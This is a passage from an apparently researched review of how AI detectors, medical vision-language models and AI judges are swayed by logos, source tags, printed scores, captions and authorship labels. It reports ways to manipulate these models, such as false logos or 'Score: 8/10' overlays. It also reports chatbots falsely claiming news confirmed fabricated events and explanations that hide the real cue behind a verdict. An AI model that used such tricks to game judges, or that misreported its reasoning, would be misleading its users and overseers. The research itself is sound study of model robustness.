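The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers say that this reasoning captures fine perceptual cues "rather than relying on superficial shortcuts". Later in the paper, they conclude that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 rely heavily on the Sora 2 logo, citing the video that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged fake only when the logo was visible.

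The two statements are hard to reconcile for Sora 2 videos. They could both hold if the first is about videos from other generators, which had no such logo to cite, so the models had to discuss textures, light and motion. Even then, a detailed discussion doesn't mean the model can tell real from fake. GPT-5 scored only 55% to 58% on videos from Veo 3.1, Wan2.2, Open-Sora 2 and HunyuanVideo. Gemini 2.5 Pro examined the flames, smoke and reflections in a silent Veo video at length, found no obvious signs of digital manipulation, and wrongly called the video real.

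As with the arrows in medical exam questions, the comparison with and without the mark is better evidence than the written reasoning.

A chatbot can reasonably rely on the logo when a person asks "is this real?" and just wants the right answer. The problem is that when the logo is missing, the models have little else to go on and tend to answer "real".

### Three chatbots and 20 false news videos

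In a January 2026 test for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos about false news claims, with and without the logo. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. They counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot did not identify the video as AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Failures with the logo | Failures without the logo |
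|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The failures include refusals to answer, which do less harm than wrong answers. However, the chatbots seldom admitted that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. Sometimes the chatbots even said the event shown was real. Given a logo-free video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that news sources confirmed the incident or that it was consistent with news reports.

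The logo served as evidence and also appeared to make the chatbots search more thoroughly for fact checks of the claim. A model that responds to a logo by searching for fact checks can reach the right answer even if the logo is fake.

The test included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. Gemini's 0% failure rate therefore doesn't show how it would classify real footage with a false logo. The sample is also small, since two questions about one video are not independent tests. But differences of 65 to 85 points are too large for these problems to explain.

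Gemini did better on pictures from Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro. It correctly identified all five that NewsGuard gave it after removing their visible marks. The likely reason is Google's invisible SynthID watermark, which would not have helped with Sora videos.

All these figures come from models that are about a year old or older, and current ones may do better. More recent checks are narrower and mostly concern hidden watermarks. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) reported that Gemini's watermark check could confuse results within a single chat. At that time, the check also recognised only content made with Google's tools. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, gave Gemini an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini replied that somebody had added Grimace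 to a real photograph of the two men. This is only one picture, but it shows that a newer version of the product could still mistake a plausible fake for a photograph.

### Missing logos

OpenAI released its Sora 2 app on September 30, 2025, and videos missing the app's watermark were common almost immediately. Within a week, tutorials on removing the watermark were on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). In October, 404 Media described an AI-generated clip of a woman proposing to a stranger on a train. One copy without a watermark had almost 5 million likes on TikTok.

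An AI-generated video can lack a logo even when nobody is trying to deceive viewers. The RobustSora researchers had to discard 4.7% of the Sora 2 clips they collected because the logo was missing, probably after a platform reprocessed the file. Google has also let users leave the visible mark off its AI content since August 2026, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026).

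AI-generated videos can keep circulating after the generator that made them closes. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now has a notice that the Sora product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. Nearly seven months later, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) debunked a Sora video of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo with a Palestinian flag.

People can also overlook a visible logo. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, describe three fabricated videos of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters. The videos had millions of views, and many viewers seem to have believed them even though all three had the Sora logo. The better chatbots may be better at noticing such a logo than a person scrolling through a feed.

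### False logos on real footage

A false logo can make real footage look fake. By October 11, 2025, less than two weeks after Sora 2 launched, tools were available for adding its logo to ordinary videos. Roboin Blog (2025) reported on these tools and warned that people could use them to pass off genuine videos as fakes.

In June 2025, the fact-checking group Annie Lab (2025) examined a clip with the logo of Google's video generator Veo in the corner. It did not treat the logo as proof that the clip was AI-generated, because anyone can add one to an authentic video. It confirmed the clip's origin through a Google image search, which labelled the content "Made with Google AI".

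It is unclear how often people have discredited real footage by adding a false Sora logo. Tools for doing this and warnings about it are documented, but the best-documented false logos are the ones that RobustSora added for its own tests. Its results are a reason for concern, since a copied logo was enough to raise false alarms in eight of ten detectors. The results probably don't show how large the effect would be on a chatbot that can read the word "Sora". The false logos were also imperfect imitations, because they stayed in one place while Sora's logo moves.

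A false logo most benefits people embarrassed by a real video. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when the public knows that recordings are easy to fake. RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) gives an example from before Sora 2, when Tesla's lawyers tried to distance the company from overblown claims by its chief executive. Until now, people trying to discredit a real video could only assert that it was fake. A false logo provides apparent evidence, and an AI model may then classify the video as fake for everyone who asks about it.

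### When to trust a logo

How much a logo should count as evidence that a video is AI-generated depends on how many AI videos have lost their logos and how many real videos have gained one. In an invented set of 1,000 videos, 200 are AI-generated and started with a logo. Suppose half of these lose it and 2% of the 800 real videos gain a false one. The second column shows the result if 90% of the AI videos lose their logos instead.

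| | Half of AI videos lose the logo | 90% lose the logo |
|---|---|---|
| AI videos with a logo | 100 | 20 |
| Real videos with a false logo | 16 | 16 |
| Chance that a video with a logo is AI-made | 86% | 56% |
| AI videos without a logo | 100 | 180 |
| Real videos without a logo | 784 | 784 |
| Chance that a video without a logo is AI-made | 11% | 19% |

In the first case, 116 videos have a logo and 100 of them are AI-generated, which gives 86%. In general, let p be the share of AI videos, r the share of those that lose the logo, and s the share of real videos that gain one. Then

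P(AI | logo) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s]

P(AI | no logo) = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

Removing genuine logos makes the remaining logos less trustworthy. The number of genuine logos falls from 100 to 20 while the number of false ones stays at 16, so false logos rise from about 14% to 44% of the total.

A missing logo is weak evidence that a video is real. If a video has a 20% chance of being AI-generated and 90% of AI videos have lost their logos, finding no logo lowers that chance only to about 18%. The chatbots in the NewsGuard test often concluded that a video was real because it had no logo, which this evidence can't justify.

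A detector that relies only on the logo would classify 884 of the 1,000 videos correctly in the first case and 804 in the second. A detector that always answers "real" would get 800 right, so in the second case the logo adds almost nothing to overall accuracy.

The chance that a video with a logo is AI-generated also depends on the share of AI videos. If only 20 of the 1,000 videos were AI-generated and half of those lost their logos, there would be 10 genuine logos and about 20 false ones, so the chance would be only 34%. If 800 were AI-generated, it would be 99%. The same logo should therefore give more confidence that a video is AI-generated on an account full of AI clips than in an archive of news footage.

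Whether 86% is high enough depends on how it is used. It is enough to label a clip of a cat playing the piano "probably AI-generated". But a court or newsroom that dismissed footage of a crime on this basis would be wrong about one time in seven. In such cases the true figure is probably lower than 86%, because people who add false logos to real videos don't choose the videos at random. Suppose 20% of the real videos in a contested category have false logos, and the other numbers stay as in the first case. Then 160 real videos and 100 AI videos have a logo, and the chance that a video with a logo is AI-generated falls to 38%.

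Independent evidence can make up for a weak logo. Miller (2025), in *Fact Check*, examined a video of a smiling riot policeman who pepper-sprays a woman. The video had Sora watermarks and came from an account devoted to improbable animal videos that were also labelled as Sora productions. Suppose such an account is ten times as likely to be the source of an AI video as of a real one. In the case where a logo alone gives a 56% probability that a video is AI-generated, or odds of 1.25 to 1, the account raises the odds to 12.5 to 1, or 93%. This holds only if the account is the original source. If somebody else added the logo and copied the label from it, the label adds no evidence beyond the logo.

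Other copies of a video can also help show where it came from. After the Louvre jewel theft in October 2025, a fake video of the robbery spread across several platforms, and many people seem to have believed it. The news agency AFP used reverse image searches to find a TikTok version with the Sora logo still visible. If one copy has a logo and another does not, somebody may have removed a genuine logo or added a false one, so it matters which copy appeared first and who posted it. A model that receives only the uploaded file cannot check either of these.

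## An AI-origin tag beside a medical image

Adding a line of text to a patient's record doesn't change the pixels of the scan, so if the line consistently changes a model's verdict on the scan, the model is responding to the words. A logo on a video does change the pixels, so it can disrupt a detector for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

In *Beyond Visual Forensics*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested such a line by asking VLMs whether medical images were authentic or AI-made. They kept each image fixed and changed one field in the accompanying record, which named the image's source. Errors in both directions matter because a forged scan accepted as genuine can support a false insurance claim, and a genuine scan flagged as fake can delay a patient's treatment.

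### One field and five inputs

The authentic images were 500 chest X-rays from the public collection NIH-CXR14, 500 pictures of skin lesions from ISIC2019, and 200 children's chest X-rays from PediCXR, a private collection that is unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each had an AI-edited version that showed a different diagnosis. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the editing instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, carried them out. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the new diagnosis was visible, the anatomy plausible and the picture realistic, and clinicians reviewed the edits that passed. The fakes are therefore difficult to detect, and all of them had already passed a check by one of the models under test, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

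Each model judged each image with five different inputs:

| Input | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Image only | The image |
| Base record | The image, basic patient details and the diagnosis |
| Hospital | The same, plus "Source: Hospital" |
| AI-preprocessed | The same, plus "Source: AI-preprocessed" |
| AI-edited | The same, plus a source field reading "Edited by Nano Banana (AI Editing Technique)" |

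For an edited image, the record gave the new, false diagnosis, so the record and the picture agreed.

Of the 17 models, five were medical VLMs, such as Google's MedGemma, and five were general open models, such as Qwen3-VL. Another five were commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and two were VLMs designed to detect fake images.

Every model had to reply in the same format. It first filled in a checklist on texture, noise, edges, anatomy and colour, and looked for contradictions. It then gave a final answer of "real" or "fake", based on everything it had received, and lastly a visual verdict, which was supposed to be based on the image alone.

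### How far the field moved the answers

This table shows how the share of correct final answers changed, compared with the base record, on average over the 17 models.

| Source field | Authentic images | AI-edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Little change | Little change, with a small fall on PediCXR |
| AI-preprocessed | A modest fall, statistically clear on NIH-CXR14 | A modest rise on all three datasets |
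| Edited by Nano Banana | −55.7 to −66.1 pp | +59.4 to +63.6 pp |

The paper reports that the explicit tag reduced recognition of authentic images by an average of "61.1%" (percentage points). MedGemma with 27 billion parameters fell the most, from recognising 97.6% of the authentic NIH-CXR14 images with the base record to none with the explicit tag. The version with 4 billion parameters fell from 100.0% to 7.6%, and the Gemini models fell almost to zero.

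The gains on edited images nearly cancel these losses, so accuracy across both kinds of image would hardly change. The tag pushed answers towards "fake" whatever the image showed. Chiu and colleagues also attribute the gains to the tag rather than to better detection.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The performance of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL collapsed on all three datasets, while that of the 8-billion-parameter version fell much less. In the InternVL-3.5 series, the larger model did better on both X-ray collections, and the two were about equal on skin images. FakeVLM, one of the two specialised detectors, was affected comparatively little by the tag, but this means little because both detectors performed poorly on medical images.

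The effect of the hospital tag is harder to interpret. It barely changed the average detection rate for edited images. Yet when the record said "Hospital", models missed between 45.9% and 74.7% of the edited images they had caught with the base record. Chiu and colleagues interpret this as harm hidden by the average. Chance may explain much of the change, because the models ran on default settings, which let answers vary between runs. If a model calls a random 10% of edited images fake on each run, its second run will miss about 90% of those it caught on the first, even with an identical record. Some correct "fake" verdicts also turned to "real" after an AI-related tag appeared, which the meaning of the tag can hardly explain. Showing each model the same record twice would reveal how many flips come from chance. Chance can't explain the explicit tag's effect on authentic images, where MedGemma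 went from nearly always right to always wrong.

### When the visual verdict changes too

The tag could change only the model's final answer, or it could also change how the model reads the image. To find out which, Chiu and colleagues looked at images whose final answer went from right to wrong when the tag appeared. They counted how often the final answer then disagreed with the visual verdict, and how often at least one checklist item reversed, for example when "texture" went from supporting "real" to supporting "fake".

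On authentic images, the general and commercial models more often changed the final answer but kept the visual verdict at "real", while in the medical models the two more often changed together. Within a series, larger models tended to change the visual verdict and the checklist less, even when the tag had overturned their final answer. On edited images, the final answer and the visual verdict mostly agreed, though there were fewer changed answers because the models had detected few fakes to begin with.

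When a model bases its judgment of an image on the AI-origin tag, its reply misleads the reader. A doctor who has seen "AI-edited" in the record and then reads the model's report of unnatural texture will think that two sources agree, when both rest on the tag. Similarly, a classifier that rates a skin lesion as suspicious because a dermatologist marked it with ink appears to give a second opinion, but its rating reflects the dermatologist's own suspicion.

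The model writes its visual verdict after reading the record and giving its final answer, so the verdict doesn't cleanly measure how the model interprets the image. The model may just be staying consistent with what it has already written. Only the image-only input gives an independent reading. The researchers note that their method may understate the conflict between image and record, since a tag that changes both verdicts leaves no visible disagreement.

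Other studies also give reason to distrust such explanations. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, found that text cues shift explanations more than visual cues do. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open ones 1.4% on attribution, which measures whether an explanation credits the cue behind it. A model can also call a document fake and still adopt its answer. Ahmed and colleagues told models in advance that all documents in their test were synthetic. Qwen3-VL-8B still switched from a right answer to the wrong one shown on the fake prescription in 343 conversations, and in 172 of them it called the prescription fake in the same reply.

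### Is following the tag an error?

A person who reads "Edited by Nano Banana" in a record would probably also conclude that the image is AI-edited. The prompt asked for a final answer based on all the evidence, which includes the tag. The tag was true on the edited images, and it is also unusually credible, since someone passing off a forged scan would write "Hospital" rather than disclose the forgery.

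This objection is stronger because the visual evidence is weak. Suppose a model calls 97% of authentic images "real", but also 90% of edited ones. A "real" verdict then multiplies the odds of authenticity by only 97/90, or about 1.08. A sensible judge with visual evidence this weak would follow a usually reliable tag in nearly every case.

But nobody has authenticated the field. It is plain text, and anyone who can edit the record can change it. A software fault could copy it into the wrong patient's file, and someone who wanted to discredit a genuine scan would write the same words. In the experiment, the tag appeared beside every image, authentic or edited, so it did not help distinguish them, but a model that judged one image at a time could not detect this. A signature would at least show who vouched for the image, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has publicised researchers'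 advice to attach one when a technologist takes the scan.

On balance, a final answer of "fake" is defensible when the record explicitly labels the image as AI-edited, provided the model cites the tag as its reason. Chiu and colleagues deliberately chose strong wording and describe the result as an upper bound. The same defence doesn't apply to the tag "AI-preprocessed", because a genuine scan cleaned up by software is still a scan of the patient. It also doesn't apply when the tag changes the model's judgement of the visual evidence, or when the model follows the tag after a user has told it not to.

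Models also rely on text in ordinary diagnosis, and there too the text is often more useful than the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays were normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the image and the clinical text, 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18%. When the researchers swapped the image instead, it was 82%. In both cases the model's answer usually followed the text.

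However, GPT-5 doesn't follow all text. Five irrelevant reports, such as one on a knee, lowered its accuracy only from 86% to 84%. It has trouble with text that is relevant to the question but wrong, as a false source tag would be.

More recent models have the same difficulty. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chest X-rays with misleading additions. A false preliminary note overturned, on average, 78.1% of the answers that had been right from the image alone, and 85.3% of the new answers matched the note. Misleading visual additions (another patient's earlier X-ray or a misplaced arrow) also overturned many answers, but only 17.6% of the new answers matched the finding that the addition suggested.

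The share of overturned answers needs some caution, because the task had 12 options and the models got only 8% to 36% right from the image alone. Guessing would get about 8% right, so some of the overturned answers had been correct by luck.

### Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment

An extended version of the paper by Chiu and colleagues proposes a remedy, Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment (SAVC). It needs no retraining. It makes the model judge the image in isolation, and it tests whether a suspicious field really changes the verdict. Take an authentic picture of a mole whose record says "Edited by Nano Banana", which MedGemma-27B has therefore called fake. The stages, with the paper's numbering, are these:

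1. **Stage 0a, finding a suspect.** A second model, GPT-5-mini, reads the record and looks for fields that could give away an answer. It has no list of such fields to work from. Here it picks out the source field.
2. **Stage 0b, testing the suspect.** MedGemma judges the picture again with a record from which the suspicious content is gone, and now answers "real". Since the verdict has changed, SAVC treats the field as a confirmed shortcut.
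3. **Stage 1, looking at the image.** MedGemma judges the picture without any record and states its confidence. Suppose it answers "real" with high confidence.
4. **Stage 2, deciding.** High confidence lets the image-only verdict stand, so the final answer is "real". With lower confidence, SAVC would have used the verdict from the cleaned record. Had Stage 0b not confirmed the shortcut, it would have fallen back on the image-only verdict.

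Chiu and colleagues tested SAVC only on images that a model judged correctly with the base record but wrongly with the tag, so accuracy on these images was zero before any remedy. They also tried telling the model to ignore the source field.

| Model and tag | Dataset | Images | Told to ignore the field | Image only | SAVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, AI-edited | NIH-CXR14 | 488 | 17.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
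| MedGemma-27B, AI-edited | ISIC2019 | 500 | 1.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| MedGemma-27B, AI-edited | PediCXR | 198 | 28.3% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | NIH-CXR14 | 44 | 11.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | ISIC2019 | 93 | 15.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, AI-preprocessed | PediCXR | 86 | 51.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

On the skin images, SAVC restored the right answer in 99.8% of the affected cases, while the instruction restored it in 1.8%. The choice of cases guarantees much of this gap. The model got every image in the table right before the tag appeared, so a method that removes the tag should usually succeed. The MedGemma counts also match the authentic images alone, since the model recognised 488 of those 500 images (97.6%) with the base record. If the table contains only authentic images, a program that always answered "real" would score 100%.

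The image-only column shows that most of the improvement came from withholding the record. For MedGemma, the rest came from uncertain cases, in which SAVC used the cleaned record. A record without a tag tends to push a model towards "real", which helps with authentic images but can hurt with fakes. On edited skin images, adding the base record lowered the detection rate from 32.4% to 10.0% for the smaller version of InternVL-3.5 and from 9.6% to 0.6% for the larger one.

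Lingshu's affected images were, by definition, those for which its verdict had changed once when the tag appeared. When Stage 0b repeated the comparison, the verdict changed for fewer than 20% of them. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the "AI-preprocessed" tag, but it would also be consistent with the original changes being largely due to chance.

### Telling a model to ignore the text

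For developers, the more useful result is that the plain instruction failed, since writing "ignore the source field" is their easiest defence. That result comes from two open models, though, and other studies had more mixed results. In Dessai's experiment, models told to ignore every annotation still moved towards an answer headed "official answer key", but GPT-5.6 Luna moved much less than the other two.

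The wording of the prompt also matters. Lee and colleagues tried two further prompts on GPT-5.5. Naming the image as the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling the model to prefer the image when image and text disagree lowered the share of right answers overturned by a false note from 76.7% to 41.1%, and by a false earlier report from 54.8% to 37.0%. Telling a model what to do in a conflict may work better than only ranking the evidence, but false notes still overturned many right answers.

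Withholding the text can work even better. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) used 499 pictures that defy common sense, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of questions correctly when it got the picture and sentence together, although the prompt already gave priority to the picture. A more forceful prompt raised this to 50.5%. The researchers then had the model describe the picture in one call and weigh its description against the sentence in a second. Accuracy reached 63.7% when the first call included the sentence and 84.2% when it did not.

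This is close to the design of SAVC, and it helped by separating the steps as well as by hiding the text, but it didn't suit every model. Kimi-K2.5 did best with the forceful prompt, scoring 68.3% against 58.8% with the full procedure, and Qwen3-Instruct did best when it received the picture and sentence together. The false text also made a large difference. After GPT-4o rewrote the sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on them without any special procedure.

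Another simple defence would be to mark the field as unverified, which worked for most of the AI judges that Shah and colleagues tested on internet standards. It is doubtful that medical models would respond to this. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning about a scan and presented the altered text under different labels. LLaVA-Med changed its answer in 38.0% of cases when the label was "Evidence" and in 18.4% when it was "Your own earlier finding". MedGemma-4B changed its answer in 42.5% to 46.9% of cases whatever the label, even when the label attributed the text to a medical student.

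A warning can also make a model easier to mislead. With the fake prescription, one script got Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abandon correct answers 89.4% of the time. That rate rose to 99.6% when Ahmed and colleagues added their notice that all documents were synthetic.

### The price of ignoring a true tag

SAVC removes a confirmed shortcut even when the shortcut leads to the right answer, as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model may correctly call an edited X-ray fake because of an accurate tag. When Stage 0b removes the tag, the verdict changes to "real", so SAVC confirms a shortcut. If the model also judges the image alone to be real, the final answer is "real", which is wrong. The published test of SAVC doesn't measure how often this happens.

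Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tag is true. Let q be the share of tagged images that really are AI-edited. From the image alone, a model recognises a share d of the edited images and a share s of the authentic ones. Following the tag gives the right answer with probability q, and ignoring it with probability qd + (1 − q)s. Following is therefore better when

q > s / (1 − d + s)

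Here is the threshold for three levels of skill at judging from the image.

| Judge | Authentic images recognised | Fakes recognised | Following the tag is better if it is true more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model (invented figures) | 97% | 10% | 52% of the time |
| Four radiologists | 92.4% | 45.0% | 63% of the time |
| A good detector (invented figures) | 83% | 83% | 83% of the time |

The radiologists' figures come from *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists detected 56.1% of the X-rays generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a real, healthy X-ray. The second method is closer to the editing that Chiu and colleagues used.

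Some models do much better on easier fakes. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 83% on a set that included X-rays made by GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. Only 7 of 17 radiologists noticed that the set contained fakes before they were told, and they averaged 75% once they knew.

For a weak model, following the tag gives very different results from ignoring it. If 90% of 1,000 tagged images really are edited, the model gets 900 right by following the tag and about 187 by ignoring it. If only 10% are edited, it gets 100 right by following the tag and about 883 by ignoring it. A hospital that tags its own teaching images honestly is probably near the first case, where SAVC would make the model much less accurate.

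An insurer that receives records from people with a stake in the outcome can't assume this. A tag that is right in nearly every file could still be false in most of the disputed ones, as with false logos on contested videos.

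## Badges and authorship labels shown to AI judges and shopping agents

AI judges, the models that developers use to score work or choose between pieces of it, often change their verdicts when a label identifies the author or endorses the work's quality. An AI-origin tag is directly relevant to whether a scan is authentic, but much less relevant to whether a story is well written or a picture matches its description, because the judge can assess those from the work itself. AI agents that shop for people also often change their choices in response to labels, though a badge may be their only evidence of something they can't check, such as how often buyers return a product.

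### Captions and boxes on generated pictures

Developers of image generators often use a VLM as a judge. It receives a prompt, such as "Generate an image with two hot air balloons on the beach", and the resulting picture, and scores how well the two match. Some developers also use these scores as training rewards, so a generator could learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether marks on a picture raise the score an AI judge gives it. They generated 500 pictures of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. For many of them they altered the instruction given to the generator, for example asking for four flamingos instead of three, so some pictures matched the original instruction well and others badly. One mark they then added was the caption "Reference Image", which suggests that the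 picture is the correct answer to compare others against. Others were a keyword from the instruction, the whole instruction, boxes around the main objects, and a plain black border.

The table shows the lowest and highest changes in average score across the subject areas for five of the eight judges.

| Judge | "Reference Image" | Keyword | Whole instruction | Boxes | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
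| GPT-4.1 | −1.7% to +6.0% | +0.3% to +6.4% | +4.0% to +7.0% | −1.5% to +18.0% | +1.6% to +11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.3% to +5.8% | +4.3% to +10.3% | +3.0% to +10.9% | −8.0% to +6.6% | +2.3% to +17.1% |
| GPT-4o | −7.6% to −0.4% | −1.2% to +9.7% | +7.5% to +44.1% | +5.7% to +80.2% | −6.1% to +13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −2.2% to +1.0% | +2.9% to +8.1% | +5.8% to +12.6% | −6.9% to +5.3% | +0.8% to +5.2% |
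| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +7.4% to +36.6% | +4.9% to +29.9% | +39.1% to +109.6% | −5.8% to +28.4% | +1.2% to +20.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the judges consistently inflate scores, but among these marks only the whole instruction raised scores for every judge and subject. "Reference Image", the only caption that endorses the picture, raised the average score in 12 of 25 cases and lowered it in 11. In every subject area, it raised LLaVA's scores and slightly lowered GPT-4o's.

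These are percentages of the original score, so a low starting point makes a change look bigger. With boxes, GPT-4o's score on indoor scenes rose 80.2%, from 1.14 to 2.05, a gain of 0.91 points. LLaVA's score on outdoor scenes rose only 39.5% with the instruction, but it gained more points (1.13, from 2.86 to 3.99).

The black border, which has no message, raised scores in 23 of 25 cases, and with GPT-4.1 mini it usually raised them more than any of the text did. A higher score after adding words therefore doesn't prove that their meaning affected the judge. For GPT-4o, Qwen and LLaVA, the whole instruction raised scores more than the border in every subject area, so its meaning probably contributed for those models. Printing an instruction written for a different picture would have been a better check.

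Hwang and colleagues count any rise in score caused by the boxes as unfair, which may be too harsh. Boxes direct attention, like the red circle that helps CLIP, so they may have helped the judge detect objects it had missed. Human raters gave the indoor scenes an average of 2.48, so if the scales are comparable, the boxes moved GPT-4o's average closer to the human one. A comparison with the human score for each picture could settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

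Prompting helped very little. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to ignore superficial changes that don't affect the match, the rise from the whole instruction fell only from 5.8% to 5.3%, and the rise from "Reference Image" stayed at 2.3%. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the effect of the border from 10.4% to 7.4% but increased the effect of "Reference Image" to 3.7%. They tested prompting only on GPT-4.1 mini, which the caption had barely affected in the first place, so LLaVA would have been a more informative choice.

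The marks also worked when the judge chose between two pictures made from the same instruction. In four of the five subject areas, one set of pictures won no more often than the other before it was marked, but won more often afterward. The paper is inconsistent about which mark was used. A caption says it was the whole instruction, but a footnote says the researchers used the strongest mark for each subject, which for this judge was usually the black border.

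### Numbers printed on a picture

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they saw beforehand, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, tested six small vision-language models for this effect using 700 street scenes from 14 cities. Each scene had six versions, printed with "Rate this image as X/10" where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, for a total of 4,200 images. The models rated the visual appeal of each scene from 0 to 10.

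This design handles the problem of the text box covering part of the picture better than most. The versions of a picture differ only in the printed number, so if an 8 leads to higher scores than a 2, the box itself can't be the reason.

Shalankin measures the effect with η² (eta squared), the share of all variation in the scores that goes with the printed number:

η² = Σₐ nₐ(mₐ − m)² / Σᵢ(sᵢ − m)²

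Here sᵢ is a single score, m is the average of all scores, and mₐ is the average of the nₐ scores given with number a. η² would be close to 0 if the number had no effect on the scores, and 1 if it completely determined them.

The results ranged from 0.18 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On average, the printed number moved Gemma's scores by 0.63 points and Qwen's by 2.42. When the number was 2, 4, 6 or 8, Qwen gave every picture that score. A printed 0 lowered its scores by 3.99 points on average, and a printed 8 raised them by 3.37.

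"Rate this image as 8/10" is a command, so a model that answers 8 may be following an instruction rather than treating the label as evidence. To check, Shalankin tried other wordings on three of the models. "Score: 8/10" had a stronger effect than the command or any other wording, and "Another person rated this 8/10" generally had the weakest effect. A bare "8/10" affected the other two models but had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

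So the models did more than obey. But the order is odd, because of these, only another person's rating gives any real information about a picture's appeal. The format may explain it, since the prompt asked for an answer with a field called "score", and a printed "Score: 8/10" looks like that field already filled in.

Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect. Shalankin also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five of the models. The classifiers identified the printed number almost perfectly from some layers, but the layers that best predicted the model's score for an unmarked picture came later. Shalankin calls the results a causal account, which is fair for the change in scores, but the classifiers show only that the number is available inside the model, not where it alters the rating.

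None of the six models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the appeal of a street has no right answer that could keep a model from being swayed. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) ran a comparable test in plain text with larger models. It gave eight judges metadata that included a prior score, and seven of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then gave lower scores. Telling the judges that the work was a revision had a separate effect, and the experiment doesn't isolate what the prior score added.

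### Swapping the author's label

Models read authorship labels on text as words rather than as part of an image. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two versions better matched the named style, such as "Cockney" or "science fiction".

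Some people saw the passages labelled only "A" and "B", others saw the true labels, which named Queneau and GPT-4, and the rest saw those names swapped. The table shows how often each group chose the passage GPT-4 wrote.

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

True labels alone could not isolate the effect of the label, because judges might have chosen the AI passage only 29.8% of the time because it was worse. Swapping the labels leaves both passages unchanged, so any difference between the second and third rows must come from the labels. That difference is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI models.

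Those figures compare two opposite pushes. Suppose judges would choose the AI passage with probability q without labels, and a "human" label on one passage and an "AI" label on the other shift the choice by b. Then

true labels: q − b

swapped labels: q + b

so b is half the difference, about 7 points for people and 17 for AI models. The average of the two rows should also come out near q. It does: 54.7% against 55.3% for people, and 47.0% against 49.4% for the models. The simple picture of a fixed bonus for the human label fits these results well.

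The label "by Queneau" might favor a text because Queneau invented the exercises and is a famous author, not only because he is human. To check this, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the AI models with labels that named no author. One version used "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and another used "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The effect was about as large each time. They did not repeat it with people, so some of the 13.7 points may still be due to Queneau's name.

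Without labels (the first row of the table), the models chose each kind of passage about equally often, and people slightly preferred the AI's. So in this collection, a human label was not a sign that judges would prefer a passage when they saw only the text.

In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 of them. The human label again helped, by 25.8 points, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing. The judges' explanations changed along with their choices, and they could treat the same feature of a passage as a strength under one label and a weakness under the other. Haverals and Martin think that the models absorbed a human prejudice in training, partly from people's ratings of AI answers. That would explain why the models favor the human label, but the experiment doesn't test it, and it wouldn't explain why their bias is so much stronger than people's.

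### "Your own selection"

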